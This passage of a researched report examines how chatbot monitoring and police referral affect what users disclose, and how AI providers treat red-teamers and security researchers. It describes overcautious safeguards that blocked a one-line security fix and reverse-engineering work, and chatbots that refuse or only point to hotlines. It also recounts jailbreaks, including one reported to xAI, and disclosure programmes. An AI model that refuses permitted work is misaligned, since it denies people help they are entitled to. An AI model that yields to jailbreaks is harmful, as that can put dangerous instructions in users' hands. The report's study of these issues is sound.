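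The usual examples of the paradox also involve harms that are remote or spread across many people, such as targeted advertising or a data leak. Fear of a specific authority can have a stronger effect. Under Secure Communities, for example, crime reporting by Hispanic victims fell by more than a quarter. A man who fears that deputies will come to his door may behave more like those victims than like someone who clicks past a cookie notice.

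People who disclose a lot can also leave out something important. Most surveys would count the user with the "medium range" secrets as a frank discloser, and a man may tell a chatbot about his drinking, his divorce and his debts but not that he has a gun. Most interview studies also recruit people who still use chatbots, so they miss anyone whom monitoring has driven away, although Chiu and Foote did include a few companion chatbot users who said they had never shared private information.

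The paradox therefore probably holds for the great majority of conversations. The evidence for it is weaker among people who have a particular reason to fear being reported, and silence would do the most harm in their conversations.

### Testing the effect of police referral

None of these five chatbot studies varied what participants knew about monitoring by the provider. They can show that people disclose a lot, that empathy encourages disclosure and that reminders make people protect identifying details, but not whether knowing about police referral makes anyone more guarded. The angry reactions that Al-Sibai collected don't show this either, because they came from lawyers, academics and others who were already following the news, and none shows a change in what somebody typed.

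An experiment could answer the question more directly. Independent researchers would use an anonymous questionnaire to find people who have had a troubling thought, such as an urge to hurt someone that they don't intend to act on. All participants would then use the same chatbot under the same actual rules, but they would be told different things beforehand. One group would see an ordinary link to the privacy policy. A second would read that employees may look at flagged conversations. A third would read that and also that the company may tell the police about an imminent threat to someone else.

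The researchers would record whether participants mentioned the thought and how plainly they described it. Afterwards they would ask participants what they had understood, how likely they thought it was that someone would read the conversation, and what they had feared. For people who were not deterred, the answers would help show whether they had misunderstood the warning, doubted that anyone would read the conversation, or not feared the consequences. If the third group understood the warning but thought detection unlikely, for example, a widely reported arrest could change their behaviour later.

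If one user in twenty has a thought of this kind, researchers running such an experiment would have to screen about 15,000 people to find 750, or 250 for each of three groups. Even then, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 percentage points or more in the share who mention it. An experiment on ordinary users discussing everyday subjects would be much cheaper, but it would mostly measure people who have nothing to withhold.

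Providers could also apply Penney's method to their own records by comparing conversations about violent feelings with conversations about neutral subjects before and after the August 2025 announcement or the news of the Florida arrest. They would have the same difficulty Penney had with the Hamas article, because news about a threat makes people curious. After the arrest, some users may have typed about shootings just to see what Claude would do. In a simple count, a rise in such messages could hide a fall in sincere ones.

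## Seeking help when a confidence may be passed on

Doctors, therapists and crisis counsellors have long faced the same choice as AI providers: they want people to speak openly about even the most serious matters, but they sometimes pass on what they hear to a parent, a hospital, an intended victim or the police. Their patients' behaviour is a better guide to that of chatbot users than most of the research on policing, because both patients and chatbot users may themselves suffer consequences from what they disclose.

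### Promises of confidentiality to teenagers

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student heard one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back. Nobody has yet run this kind of experiment on chatbots.

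Of the students who heard no promise, 53 per cent said they would return, compared with 62 per cent of those who heard the promise with exceptions and 72 per cent of those who heard the unconditional one. Promises had a smaller effect on what students would talk about. Without a promise, 39 per cent were willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 46.5 per cent of those who heard a promise of either kind.

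A doctor who is legally required to report some dangers can't honestly promise unconditional confidentiality, and neither can an AI provider that refers users to the police. When the doctor on the tape admitted the exceptions, the result was about 10 percentage points lower than with the unconditional promise. Admitting them still seems to have worked better than saying nothing about confidentiality, although that 9-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

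Saying nothing about confidentiality may affect chatbot users differently. A teenager whose doctor doesn't mention it may suspect that her parents will hear everything, so even a limited promise reassures her. Many chatbot users seem to assume that nobody is reading, so a provider that explains its exceptions would be telling them they have less privacy than they thought. The students were also only imagining a visit and may have had nothing sensitive to tell.

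Many teenagers fear that their parents will find out. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 86 per cent of those with a regular doctor said they would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57 per cent would do so about pregnancy, AIDS or drug use that they wanted to keep private. ACT for Youth's *Who Needs to Know?* cites a nationally representative study in which nearly one in five Americans aged 15 to 17 said they would not seek sexual health care because their parents might learn of it. A company that alerts a parent may consider this milder than a police visit, but the teenager may disagree.

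### Hiding suicidal thoughts from clinicians

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, gives patients a depression questionnaire that asks how often they have thought of hurting themselves or of being better off dead. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues (2019) searched Kaiser Permanente's records in Washington State for adults who had answered "not at all" and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found 42 and interviewed 26.

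Many of the 26 said they had answered truthfully, since they had not felt suicidal when they filled in the form. Several had made an unplanned attempt after drinking heavily. A promise of confidentiality would not have helped to identify them, because they had nothing to disclose yet. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what would happen to them. One imagined handcuffs and sirens, and did not know whether the therapist would call his wife.

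Fear of the consequences was more prominent among the 66 psychotherapy clients in *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), all of whom had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent said they feared what would happen outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even if they admitted to only mild thoughts. Shame was a lesser reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. The sample can't show how many clients conceal suicidal thoughts, because it included nobody who had been open about them.

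Some of this fear is mistaken, because therapists do not send everyone with a passing suicidal thought to hospital. Clearly explaining what leads to hospitalisation could therefore make some clients more open without any change in the rules. It would do less for clients whose thoughts are serious enough to lead to hospitalisation.

People may find it easier to disclose suicidal thoughts to software than to a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60 per cent of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, since suicidal thoughts come and go quickly. But if part of the difference is reluctance to tell a person, users will tell a chatbot things they won't tell a clinician, and they have more reason to object when an employee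 reads what they wrote.

### Crisis lines that can send the police

In the United States, anyone in distress can call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis line. If a counsellor believes a caller is about to attempt suicide, the line may send emergency services, including police, without the caller's agreement. Staff call this "active rescue". In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that active rescue is especially fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

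The line's operators say that fewer than 2 per cent of contacts lead to an emergency dispatch. That figure may reassure someone who is lonely, but the risk is much higher for the callers in most danger. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied counsellors' reports on 491 callers at imminent risk of suicide, and found in 2016 that counsellors had sent help without the caller's collaboration in about a quarter of cases. In about three-quarters, they had persuaded callers to help keep themselves safe.

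Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that the perceived risk of police involvement keeps some people from calling 988, even though the line involves police only as a last resort. This is plausible and fits what therapy clients say about hospitals. But their article is an opinion piece, and they don't estimate how many people stay away. Call records can't show this either, because they include only people who called.

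### Mandatory reporting and the Dunkelfeld programme

Some laws make reporting mandatory. California, for example, requires doctors to tell the police when they treat an injury from partner violence. In 2001 Michael Rodriguez and colleagues published a survey of 1,218 women in emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania. Among those whom a partner had abused in the past year, about 44 per cent opposed mandatory reporting, compared with about 29 per cent of the other women. Most of the abused women who objected wanted doctors to report only if the patient agreed. The survey recorded opinions, not whether anyone had avoided a hospital, but it shows that the people a reporting rule is meant to protect can be less supportive of it than other people.

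In child abuse cases the professional's patient may be the abuser, which is closer to the position of an AI provider. Maryland tightened its law in the late 1980s so that psychiatrists had to report abuse that adult patients disclosed in treatment. Fred Berlin and two colleagues reported in 1991 that, before the change, about seven abusers a year who were unknown to the authorities had voluntarily sought treatment at their Baltimore clinic for sexual disorders. Afterwards none did. Disclosures of relapses by patients already in treatment also fell, from about 21 a year to zero, so the law did not help the clinic identify more abused children.

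A fall to zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence comes from one clinic with no comparison group. Its patients also knew exactly what the law required, while chatbot users rarely know the rules so well. A reporting law can also protect children through reports from teachers and family doctors, even if offenders stop coming to a clinic.

By contrast, German law does not oblige therapists to report past abuse, and professional secrecy generally forbids them to. Since 2005 the Charité hospital in Berlin has run the Dunkelfeld project, which offers free, confidential treatment to people who are sexually attracted to children. *Dunkelfeld*, or "dark field", is the German term for offences that the authorities don't know about. The project advertises its confidentiality, has spread to other German cities, and has heard from thousands of people.

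The programme's appeal is clear, but its results are less so. In 2015 Klaus Beier, who leads the programme, and his colleagues compared 53 treated men with 22 on a waiting list. The treated men improved on questionnaires about self-control and attitudes that excuse abuse, but the researchers had not assigned men to the groups randomly. About a fifth of the treated men who had previously abused a child said they had done so again during treatment. Among those who had used abuse images, about nine in ten continued to do so. Andreas Mokros and Rainer Banse reanalysed the data in 2019 and found no statistically significant effect of the treatment.

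The programme shows that some people will disclose a dangerous attraction to a professional who promises not to report them. It doesn't show that the treatment prevents abuse, or how many would have sought treatment without the promise. The contrast with Baltimore suggests that the promise matters a great deal. OpenAI's planned interventions are meant to direct such people towards help, but they must do so without such a promise.

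### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

If patients keep violent thoughts to themselves because a therapist might report them, some may go untreated and kill somebody. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, looked for this effect in the laws that American states adopted after *Tarasoff*, the Californian case on a therapist's duty to protect a patient's intended victim. About half of the states had such a rule by 1986. Some made a warning mandatory, while others only allowed a therapist to break confidentiality. Because the states acted in different years, Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law with the change elsewhere. The basic equation was:

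log of homicide rate = α × mandatory + β × discretionary + γ × controls + state effect + year effect + error

"Mandatory" and "discretionary" are each 1 if the state had that kind of law in that year and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The controls included income, unemployment, policing, cocaine use and suicide rates. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend.

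Between 1981 and 2003, mandatory laws were associated with about 5 per cent more homicides. Edwards (2014), the published version, puts the increase at 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people. The effect was roughly 7 percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, which makes sense because the duty usually applies only if the therapist can identify the victim. Laws made by courts and legislatures had similar effects, and neither kind predicted car theft, robbery or manslaughter.

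Discretionary laws had no significant effect on homicide, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that they are harmless. AI providers are in much the same position as therapists in a discretionary state, because they are permitted but not required to report emergencies. If Edwards is right, making such reports mandatory could do harm.

There are reasons to doubt the 5 per cent figure. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by patients, and by people whom the law kept from becoming patients, would have to rise by about half to raise the total by 5 per cent. That is a large effect to expect from changing what therapists must do about a few of their clients. Econometricians have also since shown that comparisons of this type can mislead when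 states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time.

The laws are hard to classify. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, report that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while a 2002 survey found 27. Much of the difference comes from states such as Alabama and Georgia, where courts had said only that they were prepared to impose the duty if the right case came up.

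Many therapists also don't know what their own state requires. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 76 per cent of psychologists chose the wrong description of their state's law. Many believed they had to issue warnings when the law did not require it. If therapists in every state act as though they have a strict duty, practice should differ less between mandatory and discretionary states than the statutes do, which makes a 5 per cent difference in homicides harder to explain.

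Edwards did not observe any patients, so he can only guess how the law might have led to killings. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts or stopped going to therapy, or therapists may have turned risky people away. Edwards cites surveys in which 25 per cent of therapists in 1978, and 60 per cent in 1993, thought patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. But he points out that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, because they wanted to get rid of a law that exposed them to lawsuits.

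The direction of the result is more believable than its size. It is consistent with what suicidal patients say about concealment and with what happened in Baltimore. It also fits the original case, in which Prosenjit Poddar broke off contact with his therapist two months before he killed Tatiana Tarasoff. A report that doesn't lead to effective action can leave a dangerous person without the one professional who knew what he was thinking.

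### Who turns to a chatbot in a crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited participants in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT. Four had been actively suicidal, while most of the others described a conflict with someone close, a worsening condition or a feeling that life had become too much.

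About a third (32 per cent) had turned to the chatbot because no professional or friend was available, often late at night, while 33 per cent feared that people would judge them and 26 per cent did not want to burden anyone. Ajmani and colleagues do not list fear of being reported by a therapist or helpline among the main reasons. These reasons differ from those of the therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts, but most of the 53 were not suicidal at the time and so had less reason to worry about being hospitalised.

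These people seem to have valued the absence of a human listener. Forty-four per cent used the chatbot to vent, and several said they had told it everything. If such users learned that an employee might read the conversation, the chatbot would lose part of its advantage over a friend or a helpline, even if nobody called the police. One respondent asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder, meaning herself. She didn't say why she put it that way, but anyone who fears being identified can do the same, which would make it harder for reviewers to tell who is in danger.

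After the conversation, 60 per cent did something that clinicians would recommend. They tried a coping technique (22 per cent), sought professional care (20 per cent) or talked to someone they knew (18 per cent). None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had kept suggesting it, and the repeated suggestion added to one respondent's frustration.

The sample is small and probably favourable to chatbots, since nearly 80 per cent were satisfied with the conversation. People harmed by a chatbot may have been less likely to answer, and the sample necessarily excludes anyone who had died. But if the finding about helplines holds more widely, the standard response to suicidal users seldom puts them in touch with a person.

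### What providers do about self-harm

Most large providers show crisis resources, but they differ in whether the conversation continues. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared public policies in February 2026, Anthropic uses a classifier that makes Claude display a banner with crisis resources. Google's Gemini redirects the user to such resources and does not continue the conversation. ChatGPT continues the conversation, expresses empathy and may suggest calming exercises. xAI's Grok shares crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had no public policy on the subject.

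In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) object to chatbots refusing to help or only referring people to a hotline. They attribute these responses mainly to companies' fear of lawsuits. They want chatbots to act like the teachers and clergy whom suicide prevention programmes train to listen, ask about risk and help a person take the next step. They also suggest legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines, and several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot. The accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected still give the proposal some support, though the two groups of researchers overlap.

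Beyond the chat itself, the possible routes differ in who learns about the danger and in how much control the user has.

| Response to a risk of self-harm | Who learns about it | How the user can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources in the chat | Nobody outside the company, unless the user gets in touch | By ignoring them |
| Alert to a trusted contact | A person the user has named | By not naming anyone |
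| Alert to a parent | The parent whose account is linked | By not linking accounts |
| Referral to the police or emergency services | The state | By not writing about it |

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it might report threats against other people, but said that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no provider that referred such cases to law enforcement or connected users directly with a human helper.

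It is less certain what the company would do now. OpenAI's April 2026 post is consistent with the earlier statement but doesn't repeat it, and by saying "currently" in that statement, the company made no lasting promise. It had also announced an exception for teenagers. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

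The law would allow a company to disclose a user's conversations to protect that user, because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers danger to "any person". The clause on serious harm in Anthropic's privacy policy also covers danger to the user. Whether a suicidal adult's conversations stay private therefore depends on the company's choice, which it can change.

The number of users involved gives OpenAI a practical reason not to involve the police. Referring one in a thousand of those 1.2 million users would send the police about 1,200 cases a week, compared with just over 200 referrals for threats to others in a whole quarter. Most of the police visits would also be unnecessary. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a pioneer of suicide prevention, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would kill themselves over the next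 couple of years.

### Care or the police

No study has tested whether chatbot users confide more if the provider sends them to a doctor rather than the police. Evidence from therapy gives little reason to expect that they would, because those clients feared hospitalization most. Someone who expects to lose her freedom, her job or her children may not see a locked ward as better than a police station. Police may also come with the ambulance.

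People appear to care more about having control over what happens than about who receives the information. The abused women who opposed mandatory reporting mostly wanted a say in it, and the therapy clients wanted some limit on hospitalisation. Johnson and colleagues cite a small body of evidence that warnings do less damage when the therapist discusses them with the patient first. Therapists who had done so reported that the warning helped the relationship or made no difference, while those who had given a warning without telling the patient reported harm. These were the therapists' own impressions, and they may have discussed the warning mainly with patients they already got on with.

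Alerts to a trusted contact would probably discourage disclosure the least, because the user chooses the contact in advance and can decline to name one. But these alerts can't help users who have nobody to name, who may be in the greatest danger. Alerts to parents are harder to judge. A parent can lock away pills, which a chatbot can't, but a teenager who is afraid of her parents, or hasn't told them she is gay, may stop writing about her distress or open another account.

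How a provider connects a user with another person probably matters too. Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when one helper introduces the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot would come closer to a warm handoff if it offered to connect the user with a counsellor and stayed in the conversation until somebody answered than if it only gave a telephone number. The user would still decide whether to accept the offer.

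The experiment on chatbot users outlined earlier could test these ideas by telling one group that the company might pass on what they say to a contact they had chosen, another that it might go to a crisis team, and a third that it might go to the police. A fourth group would be told that the company never acts without consent. Comparing the others with this group would show how much any exception reduces disclosure.

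Consent is a weaker solution when the danger is to somebody else, because the intended victim has not agreed to take the risk. Even then, people other than the police may be able to help. A man who keeps imagining an attack on his brother-in-law might agree to see a therapist well before he meets OpenAI's criteria for referral to the police. But the company's published procedure describes no way for its reviewers to connect him with one.

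## Security researchers and reports of flaws

People who test a chatbot's safeguards usually have to break the provider's rules. For example, a tester has to ask a model how to make a nerve agent to find out whether it will explain. Testers acting in good faith send much the same messages as people who intend harm, so monitoring software is likely to flag both. If the provider then bans a tester, it loses someone who would have reported any flaws they found.

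Monitoring causes different problems for people who test a model and people who use one to test other software. Red-teamers attack the model itself, often by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting it to do what its safeguards should prevent. A refusal does little to hinder red-teamers, because it shows that the safeguard held, but a ban ends their work. Security engineers use the model to find flaws in other software, so a refusal is enough to stop their work.

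### Good-faith work that looks like abuse

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to repair them or from someone planning a break-in. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page distinguished between requests that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and those that also have defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic's safeguards blocked both by default, though people doing defensive work could apply for an exception.

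In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped it.

*Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) describes people who used Claude or OpenAI's Codex to work out how their own devices ran, so that they could remove advertisements from a smart television or revive a gadget that its maker had abandoned. Some got refusals or warnings, and one who had worked on Samsung televisions reported a ban for "cyber abuse". An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied that Codex users were free to reverse-engineer and that the blocks were "mostly accidental". The users may have left things out, but Gogineni's reply suggests that many of these flags were false positives. According to Koebler, people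 doing this work say they are moving to other models, including ones they can run themselves. If they do, OpenAI and Anthropic will not see the mistakes they make or what they discover.

### The case for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by 23 researchers (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), makes the main argument for protecting testers. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They gave details of only one case, to protect the other people involved. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23, had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Subscriptions lost this way soon add up to hundreds of dollars.

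Longpre and colleagues' evidence that banning good-faith testers deters others is informal. Colleagues told them of researchers who waited for others to go first, chose tamer problems, or told only close contacts what they had found. They admit that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up altogether, which would make deterrence look smaller than it is. But they were also campaigning for a change in the rules, and they describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their account shows that good-faith testers have lost access and that others worry about losing it, but not how many flaws went unreported as a result.

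Under a proposed safe harbour, an AI company would promise not to ban or sue people who test its system in good faith and report what they find. On the legal side, the company would agree not to sue anyone who followed its disclosure policy, and would treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. On the technical side, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

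A company's promise of a legal safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic and Meta both kept that decision for themselves at the time, and Longpre and colleagues called removing this discretion the most important condition of a safe harbour.

A second proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), has 34 authors and covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on competitors' models too, but the paper says that many researchers tell only one company or nobody. The proposal includes a standard form that records the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, for harmful outputs, how often they appear. A coordination centre would send the report to every affected company and, after a delay, publish it.

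Providers have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments for reported flaws), published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. The commitments quoted in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) are about lawsuits rather than bans. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to Johnson's request for comment.

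### What happened in software security

Software companies and security researchers had the same dispute long before chatbots. In August 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop a conference talk about flaws in its fare cards. A judge barred the talk, and another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. The order did not keep the flaws secret, because the organisers had already given out the slides.

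In a 2016 survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 per cent of researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw, yet 92 per cent said they generally did coordinate disclosure in some way. Researchers can worry about legal action and still cooperate, just as some Americans distrust the police but say they would report a burglary. It is hard to tell from a survey how often worry stops researchers from cooperating.

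In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security or safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said it also doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse may have found a serious fault that is not a security flaw.

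The Pentagon's first bug bounty, which ran for about four weeks in 2016, drew nearly 1,200 reports, of which 138 were valid and new. That November the Pentagon opened a permanent channel that offered legal protection but no payment, and by March 2024 the channel had handled 50,000 reports. Evidently, many people will report flaws without pay. But the channel, the publicity and the legal protection all began at the same time, so the total can't show how much the legal protection contributed.

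*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites studies finding that bounties also raise the number of reports. Only about one in nine reports to the Pentagon was useful, which suggests that more reports are not always better. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI.

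AI providers can stop a researcher's testing by closing her account. Most software vendors lacked this power, because a researcher could often examine a copy of the program on her own computer, and the vendor had to go to court to stop her. The 2022 policy and most older safe harbours deal with lawsuits and prosecution, so copying them would not protect researchers from account closure, the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers like to test Meta's Llama models partly because they can download them, and nobody can then cut off their access.

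### Bounties and reporting programmes

Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws, although the figure was only 8 per cent among companies that provide models. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI contained some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18 per cent of those that did not. By these figures, about one company in five offered any such protection.

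These policies often exclude jailbreaks. Only 3 of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. The point about sessions makes sense for risks such as one customer reading another's email, but much less sense when the session produces instructions for a weapon.

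OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than most providers. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information, though Infosecurity Magazine adds that OpenAI may still pay for a flaw that could directly harm users if it has a practical fix. OpenAI also has a private programme for biological dangers, which pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

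Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object to the terms of these private programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounty programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they find. Participants need permission to publish even after the company has fixed the flaw, and may not be free to warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy protects the public until the flaw is fixed, after which it mostly protects the company's reputation.

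Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model shows that looser terms are possible. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over its hacking abilities.

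Other companies are harder to reach. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, which is a bad sign whatever the reason. He and Gleave suspect that companies may stay silent partly for fear of liability, since a record of the danger would give future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew. This is a guess about motive, and both work in AI safety research and would benefit from better-paid and more open programmes.

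### Verified access for security work

Security engineers need the model to answer their questions, and a promise not to ban them doesn't ensure that it will. Providers have therefore begun to relax some safeguards for people who verify their identity.

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, individuals can apply for "Defense Access", which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can apply for the higher tiers, which cover authorised break-in tests and the testing of critical infrastructure. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A researcher who depends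 on the programme for a living therefore has little protection against a mistaken flag.

OpenAI's equivalent, now called Daybreak Access, also requires a government ID. Since September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a hardware passkey, a physical device without which a stolen password is useless, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

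techtipsy objects to having to hand over a passport, accept data retention and wait days for a possible refusal, all for permission to protect one's own service. But Anthropic says that nobody needs verification to review code or patch known issues, which is close to what the engineer was doing. If so, the block was a false positive, and verification makes the user do the work of correcting Anthropic's mistake.

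New laws may lead AI providers to mistake more security research for misuse. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American bills on advanced AI, four of which have become law. None of the bills punishes researchers or gives them a safe harbour, but most require large developers to plan for cyberattacks. Disclose.io infers that this duty gives developers one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests, but it doesn't stop a provider from treating such a test as misuse.

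### Who is left out

| Route | Who can use it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Pays for some flaws; excludes most minor jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Up to $50,000; non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | No payment; publication after coordinating with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Customers who pass its checks | ID and usually data retention; higher tiers for organisations only |

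A student on Claude's free plan can't apply for verification, and an independent tester can't get beyond Defense Access, regardless of her record. Well-qualified professionals can fail verification too. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Anthropic's checks immediately but failing OpenAI's, apparently because of a bug. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Knowing someone at the company can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact staff personally to get attention for their findings, which a student usually can't do.

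Identity checks also exclude people who want to stay anonymous, perhaps because they broke the terms of service to find a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Ordinary users who come across a harm have even less help in reporting it. Suppose a mother finds that a chatbot has been advising her daughter on how to hide an eating disorder. She has no exploit to submit and has probably never heard of a bug bounty. She can press a thumbs-down button, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's, they got no acknowledgement and no way to find out whether anyone would act.

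FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026, is meant for people like her as well as for researchers. It accepts any kind of flaw or incident, requires six answers and can prepare one report for several organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that the 12 existing systems require between 4 and about 20 answers each, and that warning a dozen organisations might take a day or more. At its release, however, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations.

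Reporting can also expose the person who reports. The best evidence that a chatbot encouraged someone to attack a colleague is the conversation itself, which may contain that user's own violent thoughts. If the user sends it to the provider, the provider can close the account or call the police. An anonymous report to an independent body would avoid much of that risk. Sexual images of children are a harder case, because a person who saves one as evidence may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting it.

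### Would abusers claim the exemption?

Criminals would soon learn to call their work research if that were enough to unlock a model or save an account. Some already try to get past safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking. techtipsy counters that criminals can use models without safeguards, so restrictions mainly burden honest people. That argument is fair for routine hacking but weaker for the most capable models, which nobody outside the companies can download.

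Registration makes a false claim harder, because an applicant has to give a name and usually some proof of her work. To avoid leaving the decision to companies, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits approve researchers, give them access through their own accounts and take responsibility for any misuse. This would give access to students whose university took part, but not to self-taught testers without an institution.

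Limiting what researchers may do reduces the damage when someone successfully poses as one. Johnson reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. A reviewer can distinguish someone who stops after showing that a safeguard fails from someone who keeps asking for the remaining steps. Verified users must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, and the programme bars activities such as extortion at every tier.

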